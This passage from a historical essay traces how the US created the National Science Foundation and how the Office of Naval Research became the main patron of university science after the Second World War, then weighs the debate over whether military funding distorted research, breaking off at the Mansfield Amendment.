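Harold Smith, who ran the Bureau of the Budget, warned Roosevelt that under the National Academy of Sciences the Research Board for National Security "would not be responsible to any part of the ...". Roosevelt stopped the armed services from giving the board any money. Truman confirmed the policy on 8 June 1945, writing that control of military research must stay "solely within the framework of the government". The board closed in March 1946.

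Truman sent Bush a copy of that letter four weeks before Bush submitted *Science, the Endless Frontier*. Bush had therefore been warned, at least about military research, that Truman would not let private citizens control public money. By then he had a master copy of his report, dated 31 May, and he kept the part-time board.

### One bill lapses and Truman vetoes another

In February 1946 Kilgore and Magnuson agreed on a joint bill, S. 1850. It gave Kilgore the presidential appointee he wanted, but required the President to hear recommendations from a board made up largely of part-time experts before choosing one. The board could see all the foundation's information and publish its criticisms, including members' dissenting views. This addressed much of Bush's fear of political control, though it let scientists criticize decisions rather than make them. The Senate passed the bill in July,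 but the House took no action, and the bill lapsed when that Congress ended.

Republicans controlled the next Congress, and their bill, S. 526, was much closer to Bush's plan. It passed the Senate in May 1947 by 79 votes to 8. When the House agreed, Time called it "the happy end of a two-year fight" for Bush. Truman refused to sign it, and Congress could not vote to override him because it had already adjourned.

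S. 526 gave all the foundation's powers to 24 part-time members, whom the President would appoint with the Senate's consent. They had to meet only once a year. Every two years they would choose nine members to form an executive committee, which had to meet six times a year and would normally appoint the director. The foundation would also appoint more than 70 other part-time officials to its committees and commissions.

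In his *Memorandum of Disapproval of the National Science Foundation Bill* (1947), Truman argued that the bill would stop him from doing his job. The Constitution makes the President responsible for seeing that the laws are faithfully executed, but the bill would place two layers of part-time boards between him and the foundation's director. The director would also chair a committee coordinating research across departments that answered to the President, even though he would not answer to the President himself.

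Truman's other main objection, which Kilgore's subcommittee had already made, was that most of the 24 members would work for institutions that could apply for grants. People would suspect favouritism even if every member was honest. He was happy for eminent scientists to advise the foundation part-time, but not to run it.

Truman's objection about the conflict of interest is the harder one to answer, because it does not depend on any view of the President's powers. He was less fair when he wrote that the bill implied "a distinct lack of faith in democratic processes", since elected senators had passed it by almost ten to one and Congress would still have controlled the budget. He also exaggerated when he predicted "utter chaos" if the rest of the government adopted the same principles, which nobody had proposed.

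He did not think the veto would harm science much in the short run. S. 526 provided no money for the scholarships it authorised and no new money for research. It only permitted transfers of funds from other agencies, which could carry on without the bill.

### The Steelman report

Truman was also working on science policy outside Congress. In October 1946 he had asked John Steelman, a trusted aide, to lead a study of the country's research. The first of the study's five volumes appeared three weeks after the veto.

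*Science and public policy* (Steelman, 1947) set out a programme for the next ten years. In his statement on the first volume (Truman Library, 1947), Truman listed its main recommendations, which included more emphasis on basic and medical research and effective ways to increase the supply of highly trained scientists. Steelman also set a target for industry, universities and the government to spend a combined 1 per cent of national income on research and development in 1957.

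The third volume recommended improvements in how the government managed its existing research, and Truman told the departments to consider them carefully. Bush had designed a new agency for a government he expected to stop most of its wartime research, whereas Steelman was advising one that already spent hundreds of millions of dollars a year on research through many agencies. *Inventing US Science Policy* (Blanpied, 1998) credits the Steelman study, rather than Bush's report, with designing American science policy "as we now know it".

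### What the Act settled

Early in 1948 members of Congress and the President's advisers negotiated a compromise, and the Senate passed it in May by a voice vote. A House committee approved a similar bill, but it never reached the floor. The Senate passed the same compromise again in 1949. The House finally passed its own version on 1 March 1950, by 247 votes to 126, and both houses approved a joint text at the end of April. Truman signed it on 10 May.

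The argument over control explains only part of the delay, because the President and the Senate had largely settled it by the spring of 1948. Getting a bill through the House took up most of the last two years.

Under the Act, the President appointed the director and the 24 part-time members of a National Science Board. The director served for six years unless the President removed him sooner, and sat on the board without a vote. Truman said that the Act had met his objections. It met his objection about the director, but the conflict of interest remained, because academic scientists and administrators dominated the first board and universities were the main recipients of the grants.

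Kilgore had won on the director, and Bush on basic research. Neither clearly won on geography and the social sciences, where the Act left the foundation's leaders to interpret its wording. The earliest awards went mostly to a few geographically concentrated colleges and universities, as one would expect from Bush's approach.

Congress also capped the foundation's budget at $15 million a year and kept that limit until 1953. On 27 September 1950 Truman approved a first budget of $225,000, which was enough to open an office but not to fund research. The foundation asked for nearly the maximum for its first full year and received $3.5 million. Bush had suggested $33.5 million for the first year, and Truman had recommended $40 million in 1946.

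### What the foundation lost

By 1950 other agencies had taken over much of the work Bush had wanted the foundation to do. The Public Health Service took on OSRD's medical research through its National Institute of Health, which became the National Institutes of Health (NIH) as it grew. NIH had its own laboratories, but after 1945 it also gave grants to outside researchers, and these were popular with Congress. The Act required the foundation to have a medical division, but Alan Waterman, the foundation's first director, never set one up because NIH was already supporting so much of the field.

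Nuclear research went to the Atomic Energy Commission, a civilian agency that Congress created in 1946 to control nuclear technology. It took over the wartime bomb project's facilities in January 1947 and soon became a leading patron of physics. The armed services kept defence research, and the Navy was also paying for a good deal of basic science. The Act required four divisions, which did not include the defence division Bush had proposed.

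In 1949–50 the Department of Defense and the Atomic Energy Commission accounted for 90 per cent of the government's $1 billion research and development budget, according to Blevins. Even at its legal maximum, the foundation's budget would have been 1.5 per cent of that $1 billion. The historian Daniel Kevles, whom Mills quotes, called the foundation "only a puny partner" in the federal research establishment.

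The delay also made it harder for the foundation to guide the rest of the government. The Act directed it to evaluate other agencies' research, and the Bureau of the Budget pressed it to do so, but Waterman resisted. He had come from the Office of Naval Research and knew how established agencies would react if a small newcomer started judging their work. In 1954 President Eisenhower issued an order meant to make the foundation carry out its advisory duties, and Waterman largely ignored it, Blanpied notes.

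### Would an earlier Act have helped?

In the foreword to Bush's report (NSF, 2023), Córdova blames the long delay for letting the Atomic Energy Commission, NIH and the Navy expand. This explanation is reasonable for medicine but much weaker for the other fields.

The 1946 bill, S. 1850, came closest to creating the foundation early, so it is the best test of what an earlier foundation would have changed. It would have given the foundation no authority over atomic energy, and any nuclear physics the foundation supported would have been subject to whatever controls Congress chose for atomic research. Congress would almost certainly have created the Atomic Energy Commission even if the bill had passed, because after Hiroshima it would not have left atomic energy to a foundation whose purpose was to publish research.

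The bill would have had the foundation fund some defence research, with at least 15 per cent of its research budget reserved for it. If the foundation had spent all of Truman's $40 million on research, defence would have been guaranteed $6 million, but Jewett's board had wanted $17 million just to begin. The Senate Committee on Military Affairs expected the services to keep developing their own weapons and insisted that the foundation would not compete with them. The foundation might have become a useful partner to the Army and Navy, but it could not have replaced them as patrons.

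Medicine is different because a foundation created in 1946 could have inherited a working programme of medical grants, along with the researchers who depended on it. S. 1850 reserved another 15 per cent for health and would have let the President transfer OSRD's remaining contracts, staff and funds to the foundation. The foundation's medical division would then at least have had grants to manage, although Congress might have ended up paying for two medical programmes, since NIH would still have existed and the bill explicitly protected the work of existing agencies.

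The main benefit of an earlier start would probably have been more money. The Korean War began less than two months after Truman signed the Act, and Congress was reluctant to spend much on general science during the war. It cut the foundation's first full-year request by about three-quarters. If Congress had cut Truman's $40 million by the same proportion in 1946, the foundation would still have started with about $10 million, nearly three times what it received for 1951–52.

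## How did the Navy become the main patron of university science?

While Congress argued about a civilian foundation, the Navy set up its own research office and began signing contracts with universities. A few junior officers had been planning such an office since early in the war. They wanted it to serve the Navy and did not expect it to become the government's main patron of university science.

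### The Bird Dogs

In July 1941 the Secretary of the Navy, Frank Knox, asked Jerome Hunsaker, an aeronautical engineer at MIT, to coordinate the Navy's research with the work of OSRD. Hunsaker recruited four young reserve officers from industry, teaching and patent law, and sent them to the Navy's laboratories to find out what each laboratory could do. He called them his "Bird Dogs" because they tracked down information for him, according to the Office of Naval Research's *Naval Research Reviews* (1986).

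The group later grew, and in 1961 it published its own history of ONR, *The Evolution of the Office of Naval Research*. In it, the Bird Dogs recall asking a senior submarine officer to support research on protecting submarines from new enemy weapons. He refused because his boats were doing so well in the Pacific. When an angry officer tried to hold up a project, the Bird Dogs would take out a notebook and politely ask him to repeat himself for the record.

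They expected OSRD's civilian research groups to break up as soon as the war ended. From 1942 two of them met in the evenings with George Karelitz, a Columbia professor working for the Navy, to discuss what should come next. By November 1943 they had outlined a plan for a central research office under the Secretary of the Navy, led by an admiral, with its own money from Congress and a strong advisory committee of scientists. In September 1944 they added an emphasis on basic research and proposed that an Assistant Secretary of the Navy oversee the whole effort.

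The Navy's bureaus, which developed and bought its ships, guns and aircraft, did not want a central office interfering with their research. In 1943 Rear Admiral Julius Furer, who had succeeded Hunsaker as coordinator, suggested giving his office slightly more power but no more money. The bureaus objected so loudly that he had to drop the idea. A year later he recommended creating the post of Assistant Secretary that the Bird Dogs had proposed, but James Forrestal, who had become Secretary of the Navy, received the proposal coldly.

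### The board that failed

Furer also looked for an answer outside the Navy. After Bush warned the services in the spring of 1944 that OSRD would close, Furer called a conference of 43 senior people from the Army, the Navy and OSRD. They agreed that the services probably could not keep the best scientists interested or get enough money for a vigorous research programme. The conference led to the Research Board for National Security, which Jewett had hoped to make permanent. Karl Compton became its chairman.

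Roosevelt cut off the research board's money in March 1945, and the Secretaries of War and the Navy dissolved the board with a joint letter on 18 October. The Bird Dogs, who had helped to organise it, thought it had at least taught senior officers and members of Congress to take research seriously.

Its failure left the Navy with more reason to build its own office, which would meet Truman's demand for government control by definition.

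On 19 May 1945 Forrestal created the Office of Research and Inventions. It combined the coordinator's office with the Naval Research Laboratory and the Special Devices Division, which brought $24.65 million in contracts with it. Forrestal put Vice Admiral Harold Bowen in charge, and Furer lost his post. The Bird Dogs feared their plan would be abandoned. They had arranged to bypass their superiors and present it to Roosevelt, but he died before they could. To their surprise, Bowen took up the plan with enthusiasm.

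By September 1945 they had drafted a bill, which by their account was almost unchanged when it became Public Law 588 on 1 August 1946. The law established ONR to "plan, foster, and encourage scientific research" for the sake of future naval power and national security. It also created the Naval Research Advisory Committee of eminent scientists. The bill took less than a year to pass, while the bill for the NSF took nearly five. It helped that ONR would be an ordinary part of the Navy Department, so Congress did not have to settle who should control it.

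### Was it an accident?

The political scientist Harvey Sapolsky, in *Science and the Navy*, calls the ONR of 1946 to 1950 a "surrogate national science foundation". He argues that it took on this role largely through "a bureaucratic accident", not because the Navy was especially enlightened.

Bowen's career gives some support to this view. He wanted ONR to develop nuclear propulsion for ships, Zuoyue Wang writes in his entry on the office in Rothenberg's *The History of Science in the United States* (2001). Ross Gunn of the Naval Research Laboratory had already wanted the Navy to start work on it as soon as he heard about nuclear fission in January 1939, according to the Naval Submarine League. But Bowen lost nuclear propulsion to the Bureau of Ships, and the Bird Dogs' ideas soon came to dominate ONR. If he had won, the office might have spent its money and attention on reactors.

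The officers' account fits Sapolsky's claim surprisingly well. They say that the effects of their victory went "far beyond the expectations of the authors". They had designed an office to work alongside whatever civilian agency Congress created, but Congress didn't create one for four more years. OSRD was closing, and the Navy was the only agency with the legal power to replace it. Forrestal, Bowen and Bowen's deputy Luis de Florez arranged to transfer money left over from the war, and ONR used it to fill the gap.

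However, the officers had put basic research in their plan in 1944, well before anyone knew how long Congress would take. The Navy was also offering universities contracts for basic research before ONR legally existed. So Sapolsky is probably right that ONR became a national patron by accident, but its support for basic research was deliberate.

The Bird Dogs were writing fifteen years later and had an obvious interest in taking the credit. Bowen's autobiography, as summarised in the Office of Naval Research's *Naval Research Reviews* (1957), lists de Florez, two senior Navy Department officials and an oil-company executive among those who helped most, none of whom was a Bird Dog. A 1968 issue of the same magazine says the young officers "materially assisted" their superiors. These accounts disagree about who deserves the credit, but they all describe people who set out to create a research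 office.

### From a professor's idea to a contract

The Navy had money for research, but after four years of war many scientists wanted to forget the Navy and return to their own work. Captain Robert Conrad, who had worked with the Bird Dogs under Furer, toured the leading universities in the winter of 1945 to win them over. He and the Navy's lawyers also devised a new kind of contract. Each university would sign one general agreement, and the Navy would attach a task order for every new project. Scientists could do basic research under these contracts and publish their work. Harvard, Chicago, California, Caltech and MIT soon agreed.

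Dartmouth Alumni Magazine's *Research for Navy* (1949) describes an ordinary project of the period. Gordon Hull, a physicist at Dartmouth College, was studying how far very short radio waves behave like light. He had begun the work during the war at Bell Telephone Laboratories, in connection with radar research, and continued it at Dartmouth with ONR's support.

ONR invited scientists to send in their own proposals instead of asking for bids. Arthur Laufer, an ONR official who later wrote about its methods, says this was revolutionary in 1946.

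The proposal went to one of ONR's branch heads. Emanuel Piore, who directed the Physical Sciences Division, describes its branches in *Investment in Basic Research* (1948). There were eight, each run by a civilian scientist with research experience in the field. Some of these scientists were professors on leave for a year or two, and ONR liked having them because they still knew the problems researchers faced.

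The branch head considered five things:

1. the scientific merit of the project;
2. the ability of the investigators;
3. the training it would give to young scientists;
4. the university's background in the subject, and whether its administration endorsed the project;
5. the possible effect of the research on the Navy's present and future needs.

The branches used different methods to judge the first four. Committees of the National Research Council, the research arm of the National Academy of Sciences, reviewed every proposal in the earth sciences, astronomy and pure mathematics. ONR created committees for the chemistry and nuclear physics branches, with members from outside the Navy. The electronics branch sent proposals to scientists in the Navy's bureaus and laboratories, because the Navy already had experts in that field. A proposal like Hull's might well have gone to them.

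Piore says ONR deliberately tried three ways of choosing basic research because nobody knew which was best for a government. He does not explain how the branches judged the fifth criterion, usefulness to the Navy, but the branch heads were presumably free to interpret it broadly.

The branch head then sent his recommendation to an executive committee, which made its own recommendation to the Chief of Naval Research. If the Chief approved, ONR added the project to the university's contract. The selection process was demanding because ONR was receiving about three times as many worthwhile proposals as it could afford.

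In return, the Navy wanted a report or, preferably, a paper in a scientific journal, and it kept other reporting to a minimum. The money could pay graduate students to work as research assistants, which Laufer calls a significant innovation.

ONR encouraged scientists to publish. Piore thought classifying basic research resulted from "ignorance, fear, and lack of confidence", and only three of his division's 500 or so university projects were classified. Either the investigator or the Navy could raise the question of secrecy. ONR would then consult the scientist and his university about whether to continue the secret part on campus or move it to a commercial or naval laboratory.

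By these rules, ONR was a mission agency that behaved in many ways like a grant agency. Its legal form obscured this, since ONR used only contracts until it added grants in 1959, according to the Office of Naval Research's *Records Overview for Researchers*.

The system also depended heavily on personal trust. Piore later told ONR's historian that it had worked only because people knew each other from the war and could "cut through miles of red tape" by calling a friend. This made ONR quick, but it must have been less helpful to scientists without friends in Washington. ONR's early money went mainly to large universities, which had been the first to plan their research. By late 1948 smaller institutions had about 40 per cent of the projects in Piore's division, though not necessarily the same share of the money.

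### How much the Navy spent

Time reported in 1946 that the Navy had signed research contracts for $600,000 with MIT, $350,000 with Chicago, $280,000 with Caltech, $220,000 with Texas and $200,000 with Cornell. The Navy expected to spend about $45 million on research, much of it on basic science in universities. Before the war, the research budgets of all American universities had totaled about $30 million a year.

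| Date | Extent of ONR's programme | Source |
|---|---|---|
| November 1948 | About 150 colleges and nonprofit institutions in 36 states, Alaska and the District of Columbia | Piore |
| 1949 | 1,200 contracts at 200 institutions, employing 3,000 scientists and 2,500 graduate students | Laufer |
| Late 1950 | More than 1,200 research programmes in over 200 university and industrial laboratories, about 90 per cent of them basic | Rear Admiral Solberg, Chief of Naval Research |

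In 1948 Piore's division was spending about $20 million a year and supporting about 1,800 senior investigators. In the previous financial year, nuclear physics had received 30 per cent of its funds and the rest of physics 15 per cent. Mechanics and materials got 12 per cent, electronics 11, geophysics 9, mathematics and chemistry 8 each, and fluid mechanics 7.

Nuclear physics needed large machines and large teams, but most projects were small. Piore says the average project outside nuclear physics cost about $20,000 a year, although this seems too low. If nuclear physics still took 30 per cent of the money, the other fields had $14 million, or at least $28,000 per project.

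In 1948 a single division of ONR was already spending almost six times what the NSF would receive for its first full year. The armed services as a whole spent far more. *Some Thoughts on Federal Science* (Piore, 1954), a speech to physicists, put the Defense Department's then-current research and development budget at about $1.3 billion. Most of that had nothing to do with universities, since it also covered weapons development. The 90 per cent share of federal research spending that the Defense Department and the Atomic Energy Commission held in 1949–50 is therefore a poor guide to their share of university research. But a university scientist who wanted federal money for physics in those years would have had few other sources.

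### The computing programme

In June 1946 ONR invited Mina Rees to set up its mathematics programme. She had been executive assistant to the head of OSRD's Applied Mathematics Panel, and a naval officer she had dealt with there suggested her to Alan Waterman, ONR's chief scientist. She doubted that mathematicians would want military money in peacetime, and took the job only after consulting friends.

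In *The Computing Program of the Office of Naval Research, 1946-1953*, Rees (1982) recalls that she began by travelling around the country to ask senior mathematicians what kind of programme they wanted and whether they would take part. The Navy gave her no guidelines except the text of Public Law 588. She says she and her colleagues decided to support pure and applied mathematics, statistics, the development of computers, and numerical analysis, which is the study of how to get accurate answers out of long calculations. They included numerical analysis so that people would know how to use electronic computers well once the machines were ready.

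Her staff also looked out for useful mathematics, and soon noticed George Dantzig's work on linear programming, a method for finding the best plan within fixed limits. For example, it can find the cheapest way to supply several bases from several depots with limited stock. Dantzig's work led to a large ONR programme on logistics.

ONR's main computer projects were at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton and at MIT. It also took part in a programme at the National Bureau of Standards, the government's measurement laboratory. The Bureau built two computers, the SEAC and the SWAC, and the programme helped bring about the UNIVAC, a commercial machine produced for the Census Bureau. ONR also kept track of computers being built elsewhere, and A. E. Smith of its Computer Branch compiled *A Survey of Large-Scale Digital Computers and Computer Projects* with help from Rees.

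The MIT project, called Whirlwind, began in 1945 as an assignment to build an aircraft simulator that would respond as quickly as a real aircraft. ONR, created later, inherited the project. From about the start of 1947, the engineers put most of their effort into a general digital computer, according to Robert Everett's *The Whirlwind I computer*. They remained interested in machines that could respond to events as they happened, and the Air Force joined ONR as a sponsor.

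ONR supervised its small projects lightly but watched Whirlwind more closely. This is understandable, since Whirlwind was an expensive machine whose parts could fail. Its engineers wrote quarterly reports, and by early 1950 they had reached MIT's *Project Whirlwind Summary Report No. 22* (1950), which has separate sections on vacuum tube life and component replacement. MIT's *Project Whirlwind Summary Report No. 32* (1952), from the end of that year, also covers an academic programme in automatic computation and numerical analysis.

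Rees judged that by 1953 the Princeton and MIT projects had produced important results, and that numerical analysis had become a respectable field of mathematical research. She was assessing a programme she had founded, but Whirlwind's later history supports her judgement. In its reproduction of *Project Whirlwind* (Redmond and Smith, 1975), the MITRE Corporation traces its origins to the Whirlwind computer through SAGE, the American air-defence system.

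The Navy gave its scientists different amounts of freedom within this programme. Rees let mathematicians help decide what to support, and the work only had to be of long-range interest to the Navy. Whirlwind began as a project to build a military device, and its engineers arrived at a more general machine while working on it. Both cases fit Public Law 588, which specified the Navy's purpose but contained almost nothing about research topics.

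### Pressure to be useful

Time reported in 1946 that thoughtful scientists were "thoroughly alarmed" at their new military paymasters, who they feared would steer American science towards weapons. ONR soon had critics inside the Navy too. Wang notes that in the late 1940s, when the Navy was cutting its research and development budget, some officers questioned why it should pay for academic basic research at all.

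Piore described ONR's response in a 1948 article. The Navy planned to hold its spending on basic research at about the 1948 level, to keep a balance with its other activities, and science would have to look elsewhere for more. He therefore supported creating the NSF, but he did not want it to be the only government agency paying for basic research, because a monopoly might become narrow-minded. He also thought an agency would develop equipment badly if it lost touch with research.

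In November 1950, five months into the Korean War, a Washington Post editorial suggested that military programmes always favoured applied science. Rear Admiral Solberg, the Chief of Naval Research, wrote to object. *Basic research in the Office of Naval Research* (Gray, 1951) reports his claim that about 90 per cent of ONR's research programmes were basic, "with no 'applied' strings attached". Solberg was defending his office to newspaper readers who admired pure science, and he might have emphasised something else to admirals.

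According to Wang, the war helped the Office of Naval Research (ONR) deflect its critics in the Navy, but the office also became more cautious about how it justified basic research. The December 1951 issue of ONR's *Naval Research Reviews* included an article on better charts for jet pilots and another on surface physics, which opened with the practical advances the field had made possible. One issue is weak evidence, but this presentation is consistent with Wang's account.

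Laufer tells a story about one such justification. A senator asked why the Navy was paying a biologist to study the sweat glands of Aboriginal Australians. ONR replied that they sweat very little, and that knowing why might help crews living in confined spaces under the sea, where removing water vapour is a serious problem. The senator was satisfied. The biologist regarded the project as basic research, but the Navy could honestly call it useful. Little biology would probably fail this test, so passing it could protect a scientist's freedom while giving Congress little evidence of his value to the fleet.

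The government made the requirement more explicit in 1954. President Eisenhower's order on the NSF's role encouraged other agencies to support basic research "closely related" to their missions. Piore, by then ONR's chief scientist, told the physicists that the phrase was somewhat inconsistent if they took it literally. He explained that ONR planned to support three kinds of field:

- fields so important to the Navy that it had to take almost national responsibility for them, such as oceanography;
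- fields that were vital to the Navy but also to other agencies and industry, such as the physics of solids;
- fields with no obvious naval use, where ONR wanted "listening posts" and contact with the most imaginative scientists.

Piore believed that the third group might eventually affect naval technology the most. This argument is reasonable for a navy that cannot predict which discoveries it will need. It is also convenient for an office that wants to fund good science, because almost any field could qualify as a listening post. This left ONR a good deal of freedom, but it had to keep persuading the Navy that the third group was worth the money. Sapolsky writes that bureaucratic struggles eventually wore away ONR's independence.

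### Waterman moves to the NSF

Alan Waterman worked in OSRD before becoming ONR's first chief scientist. He and Conrad carried out the policies that the Naval Research Advisory Committee set. Truman then chose him as the first director of the NSF, and he took office on 6 April 1951. That May, the NSF wrote to a House subcommittee that it expected to spend the rest of the financial year, to the end of June, organising itself (National Science Foundation, 1951).

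He brought experience of running a large programme that scientists trusted. Laufer says ONR's policies became the model for the NSF and for the other agencies that later began to fund research. The Chief of Naval Research made the same claim in 1986. Both men worked for ONR, so their word alone is not enough to establish how much it influenced the NSF, but several of ONR's practices clearly suited the new agency. Scientists could propose their own topics, publish their results and train students with the money, and the government did not supervise them closely.

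Unlike ONR, the NSF did not consider a proposal's possible value to the Navy. It also relied on panels of scientists and reviews by mail, whereas ONR had deliberately used several methods to choose projects and sometimes left the choice to its own staff. In 1954, Piore worried that government agencies and private funders were all starting to use committees to judge small, separate projects. He thought they would get "a good average program" but might miss exceptional work.

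ONR, Waterman's old office, also began to hand over some of its subjects to the NSF. It decided to reduce its support for cryogenics, the study of very low temperatures, on the understanding that the NSF would take over that funding. ONR would still pay for low-temperature experiments that were part of another programme, such as its research on solids.

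## Did military money change what scientists studied?

ONR let scientists propose their own topics and publish their results, but a university physicist who wanted government money in 1950 had few other places to get it. Scientists who depend on one patron may come to share its interests. The historian Paul Forman thought this had happened to American physics. His claim, known as the distortion thesis, is that military money changed which questions postwar scientists asked, as well as how many they could pursue.

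### Forman and Kevles

Forman (1987), in *Behind Quantum Electronics*, based his argument on who funded the research. According to his figures, cited in Kaiser's MIT lecture course *Physics in the 20th Century* (2020), the military supplied 96 per cent of the funds for academic physics research in 1949 and 98 per cent in 1954. The figures are so high that they probably include money from the Atomic Energy Commission, counted as military because the Commission made the country's nuclear weapons.

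Forman's main example was quantum electronics, which uses the way atoms and molecules absorb and emit radiation to build devices. One such device, the maser, amplifies microwaves. When a microwave of the right frequency passes through molecules with surplus energy, they release that energy as more of the same wave. This kind of physics could help provide the better radar, quieter receivers and more accurate clocks that the armed services wanted. Forman inferred that physicists had turned towards techniques and devices because their patrons valued such work. The physicists still believed that they chose their subjects freely and were using the military, but he thought the military was using them more.

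Physicists acknowledged the connection at the time. Phelps and Pollard (1956) wrote in *Physics, physicists, and security* that for fifteen years a high proportion of American physicists' working hours had been related to national security "in one way or another." That phrase could cover designing a warhead or measuring a molecule on a Navy contract, and Forman's thesis depends on how much of the work was closer to weapons design.

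Daniel Kevles replied in *Cold war and hot physics* (1990) that there is no undistorted physics to compare military-funded physics with. Physicists have always needed patrons, and he thought they had used military money to pursue their own questions. He describes physics as flourishing and diversifying under defence patronage. Quantum electronics and microelectronics grew, but so did high-energy particle physics, which had much less to do with weapons.

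The origin of the maser fits both accounts. Charles Townes, a Columbia physicist, had the idea in 1951 while he was in Washington for a Navy committee on very short radio waves, which the Navy wanted for its equipment. Forman could cite the committee as evidence, but Townes wanted the waves to study molecules, which is consistent with Kevles's account.

Kevles is right that no patron is neutral, but Forman's thesis could still be true. We can ask what physicists would have studied if the same money had come from the NSF, without treating either outcome as natural. Funding totals cannot answer that, since both historians accept that the military paid for most of the research. The best evidence would be the plans scientists made before they knew who would pay, together with the proposals each patron rejected. It would also help to follow scientists whose patron changed while their budgets stayed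 about the same. If Forman is right, their research questions should have changed too.

Military money could have affected science in at least four ways. It could have influenced which fields grew, which problems scientists worked on within a field, which results were kept secret, and what students learned. The evidence is much better for some of these effects than for others.

### Fields: the Navy and the ocean

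The Navy had good reasons to study the sea. Its submarines hid there, and sonar, which finds submarines by sound, depends on how temperature and pressure bend sound waves. Naomi Oreskes, a historian of science, argues in her book *Science on a Mission* (2021) that the Navy's patronage affected the content of oceanography. Watkins and Ohnesorge, in a review also titled *Science on a Mission*, find her case compelling and careful.

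According to Science News' *A new book explores how military funding shaped the science of oceanography*, Navy money revolutionised knowledge of plate tectonics (the slow movement of pieces of the Earth's crust) and deep-ocean circulation. Marine life got much less attention. In 1965 the marine scientist Frederick Aldrich proposed looking for giant squid with *Alvin*, a Navy-funded research submarine operated by the Woods Hole Oceanographic Institution, but the Navy was more interested in the sea floor and the water its submarines travelled through.

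IsisCB, a bibliography of the history of science, describes the funding in Oreskes's account as "both enabling and constricting". It is easier to show that the funding enabled research. Aldrich could only ask for *Alvin* because the Navy had paid for it, so he would probably not have seen his squid without the Navy either. Showing that the Navy held marine biology back would require evidence that it drew away people and ships that biologists would otherwise have had, or that another patron would have paid for the biology. Still, the gap in marine biology mattered. In 1977 geologists diving in *Alvin* found communities of animals living without sunlight around hot springs on the Pacific floor, which hardly anyone had thought to look for.

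A reviewer in the journal Oceanography reads Oreskes as arguing that a funder's motives taint research, so that people should perhaps not trust the results. But scientists who neglect squid can still map the sea floor correctly, and a navy that steers by that map has good reason to want it accurate.

Oceanography is therefore good evidence that a military patron can decide which parts of a science grow.

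### Problems within a field

Military agencies often paid for research that had no military use. *Robert Dicke and the naissance of experimental gravity physics, 1957-1967* (2016) describes how they supported Dicke's group at Princeton, which tested theories of gravity. The group often followed up new ideas without getting approval and told the agencies afterwards. The agencies may have reasoned that the work was cheap, harmless and kept them in touch with people whose advice they might want. That last reason is close to what Piore meant by a "listening post".

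The Army paid for pure mathematics on similar terms. In 1970 the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, examined some of the files. Its report, *Implementation of 1970 Defense Procurement Authorization Act*, describes three of these projects. One, on Riemannian geometry, had received about $289,000 over 16 years. Five Army laboratories had accepted it but commented that it had no direct application to their needs. Another had received about $343,000 over 15 years, largely because of the investigator's reputation. The Army had renewed it eight times with no sign that anyone had considered its relevance.

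These projects are not typical, because the GAO was reviewing research the services had just rejected as irrelevant. But they show that a scientist could take military money for more than a decade without shifting his research questions towards weapons.

Weapons did draw physicists to some new problems. In the early 1960s the military hoped to shoot down missiles with lasers. Physics Today's *Cold War science* summarises an article by the historian Benjamin Wilson, who argues that this prospect gave rise to nonlinear optics. The field studies light so intense that it changes how a material responds to it. Physicists might have taken up the subject anyway once they had lasers, though perhaps later and in smaller numbers.

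Patrons can also steer research through their calls for proposals. *Basic Research, Lethal Effects* (2024) finds that recent American defence calls for basic research on AI favour applicants who describe outcomes of military interest. It is hard to tell from such calls how many applicants change their research and how many only describe it differently. On whether military money changed which problems scientists studied within a field, there are good individual cases on both sides but little evidence about science as a whole.

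### Secrecy

Secrecy has the clearest effects, because scientists know when they are not allowed to publish. Bruce Heezen and Marie Tharp, who mapped the ocean floor at Columbia University, could not publish detailed contour maps because the Navy had classified the depth measurements. Instead, they drew the underwater landscape as it might look from above, which showed other scientists where the mountains and valleys were but not their exact depths.

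Piore's figure of three secret projects out of about 500 suggests that classification was rare in ONR's basic research. But Wilson describes how the founders of nonlinear optics moved smoothly between secret research for government contractors and open research at elite universities. Their colleagues could read the open papers without knowing which secret problem had prompted them. There is good evidence that secrecy restricted research, but it concerns a few subjects, such as the sea floor and missile defence.

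### Students at MIT and Stanford

Stuart Leslie's *The Cold War and American Science* (1993) describes two universities that grew with military support. MIT's Research Laboratory of Electronics took over people and equipment from the wartime radar laboratory, and all three armed services funded the new laboratory. At Stanford, the dean of engineering, Frederick Terman, used military contracts to build up electronics research, including work on the tubes that generate microwaves for radar. Many of his students went to work for nearby companies that sold equipment to the military.

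Leslie argues that the contracts also changed teaching. Professors based their courses and textbooks on the problems they knew best, which were often ones they had worked on for the military. Their students then learned these problems as the core of the subject, and could pick up the military's priorities without ever signing a contract themselves. This is a more plausible route for distortion than officers turning down proposals, because it doesn't require anyone to give an order.

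However, Leslie chose two universities with unusually close military ties, and much of his evidence comes from engineering, where people expect to work on a customer's problems. He shows how military money could influence teaching, but not how common this was elsewhere. Such influence is also not always objectionable. *Science policy and the Cold War* (2017) points out that most people would think universities were right to develop weapons during the Second World War.

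There is stronger evidence that military money affected how many scientists the country trained and where they worked. *Retreating from Science* (Gross, Sampat and Zhang, 2026) examines the effects of the Defense Department cutting its funding of university research by nearly two-thirds between 1970 and the mid-1970s. Universities produced fewer PhDs, and fewer PhDs went into the defence industry. Those numbers cannot show whether the remaining students learned a different kind of physics.

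### Scientists who refused

Norbert Wiener, an MIT mathematician, spent part of the war working out how to predict an aircraft's path so that a gun could hit it. A scientist at an aircraft company later asked him for a copy of a wartime report. Wiener refused because he expected the company to use it for guided missiles. In his letter of refusal, which the *Atlantic Monthly* published in January 1947, he added that he would not publish future work that might do damage in the hands of militarists.

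Wiener objected to how the military would use his research, not to its influence on what he studied. Refusing was also easier for him because he had a permanent post and needed little equipment. A nuclear physicist who refused might have lost his accelerator.

By 1969 the Vietnam War had made military research unpopular on many campuses. On 4 March scientists and students at MIT stopped their research for a day to discuss the misuse of science. A faculty group behind the protest, the Union of Concerned Scientists, wanted to redirect research from weapons to environmental and social problems.

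Later that year, protesters targeted MIT's Instrumentation Laboratory, which designed guidance systems for missiles. MIT made it an independent organisation in 1973, and it continued to do military work. The separation changed the university's relationship with the military, but it probably didn't change how much research was done on missile guidance.

### The Mansfield Amendment

Congress tried to restrict military patronage by law. Mike Mansfield, the Democratic leader in the Senate, thought the Defense Department was paying for science that had little to do with defence. In February 1970, Physics Today reported his comparison of the department's spending with the NSF's. If Congress granted the department's full request, the department would spend $311 million on the kind of basic research universities usually do, while the NSF would spend $277 million.

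The Mansfield Amendment, section 203 of *Public Law 91-121*, became law on 19 November 1969. It barred the Defense Department from spending that year's research funds on any project without a "direct and apparent relationship to a specific military function or operation".

The department told the services to review all their research but gave them no criteria. The services reached very different results:

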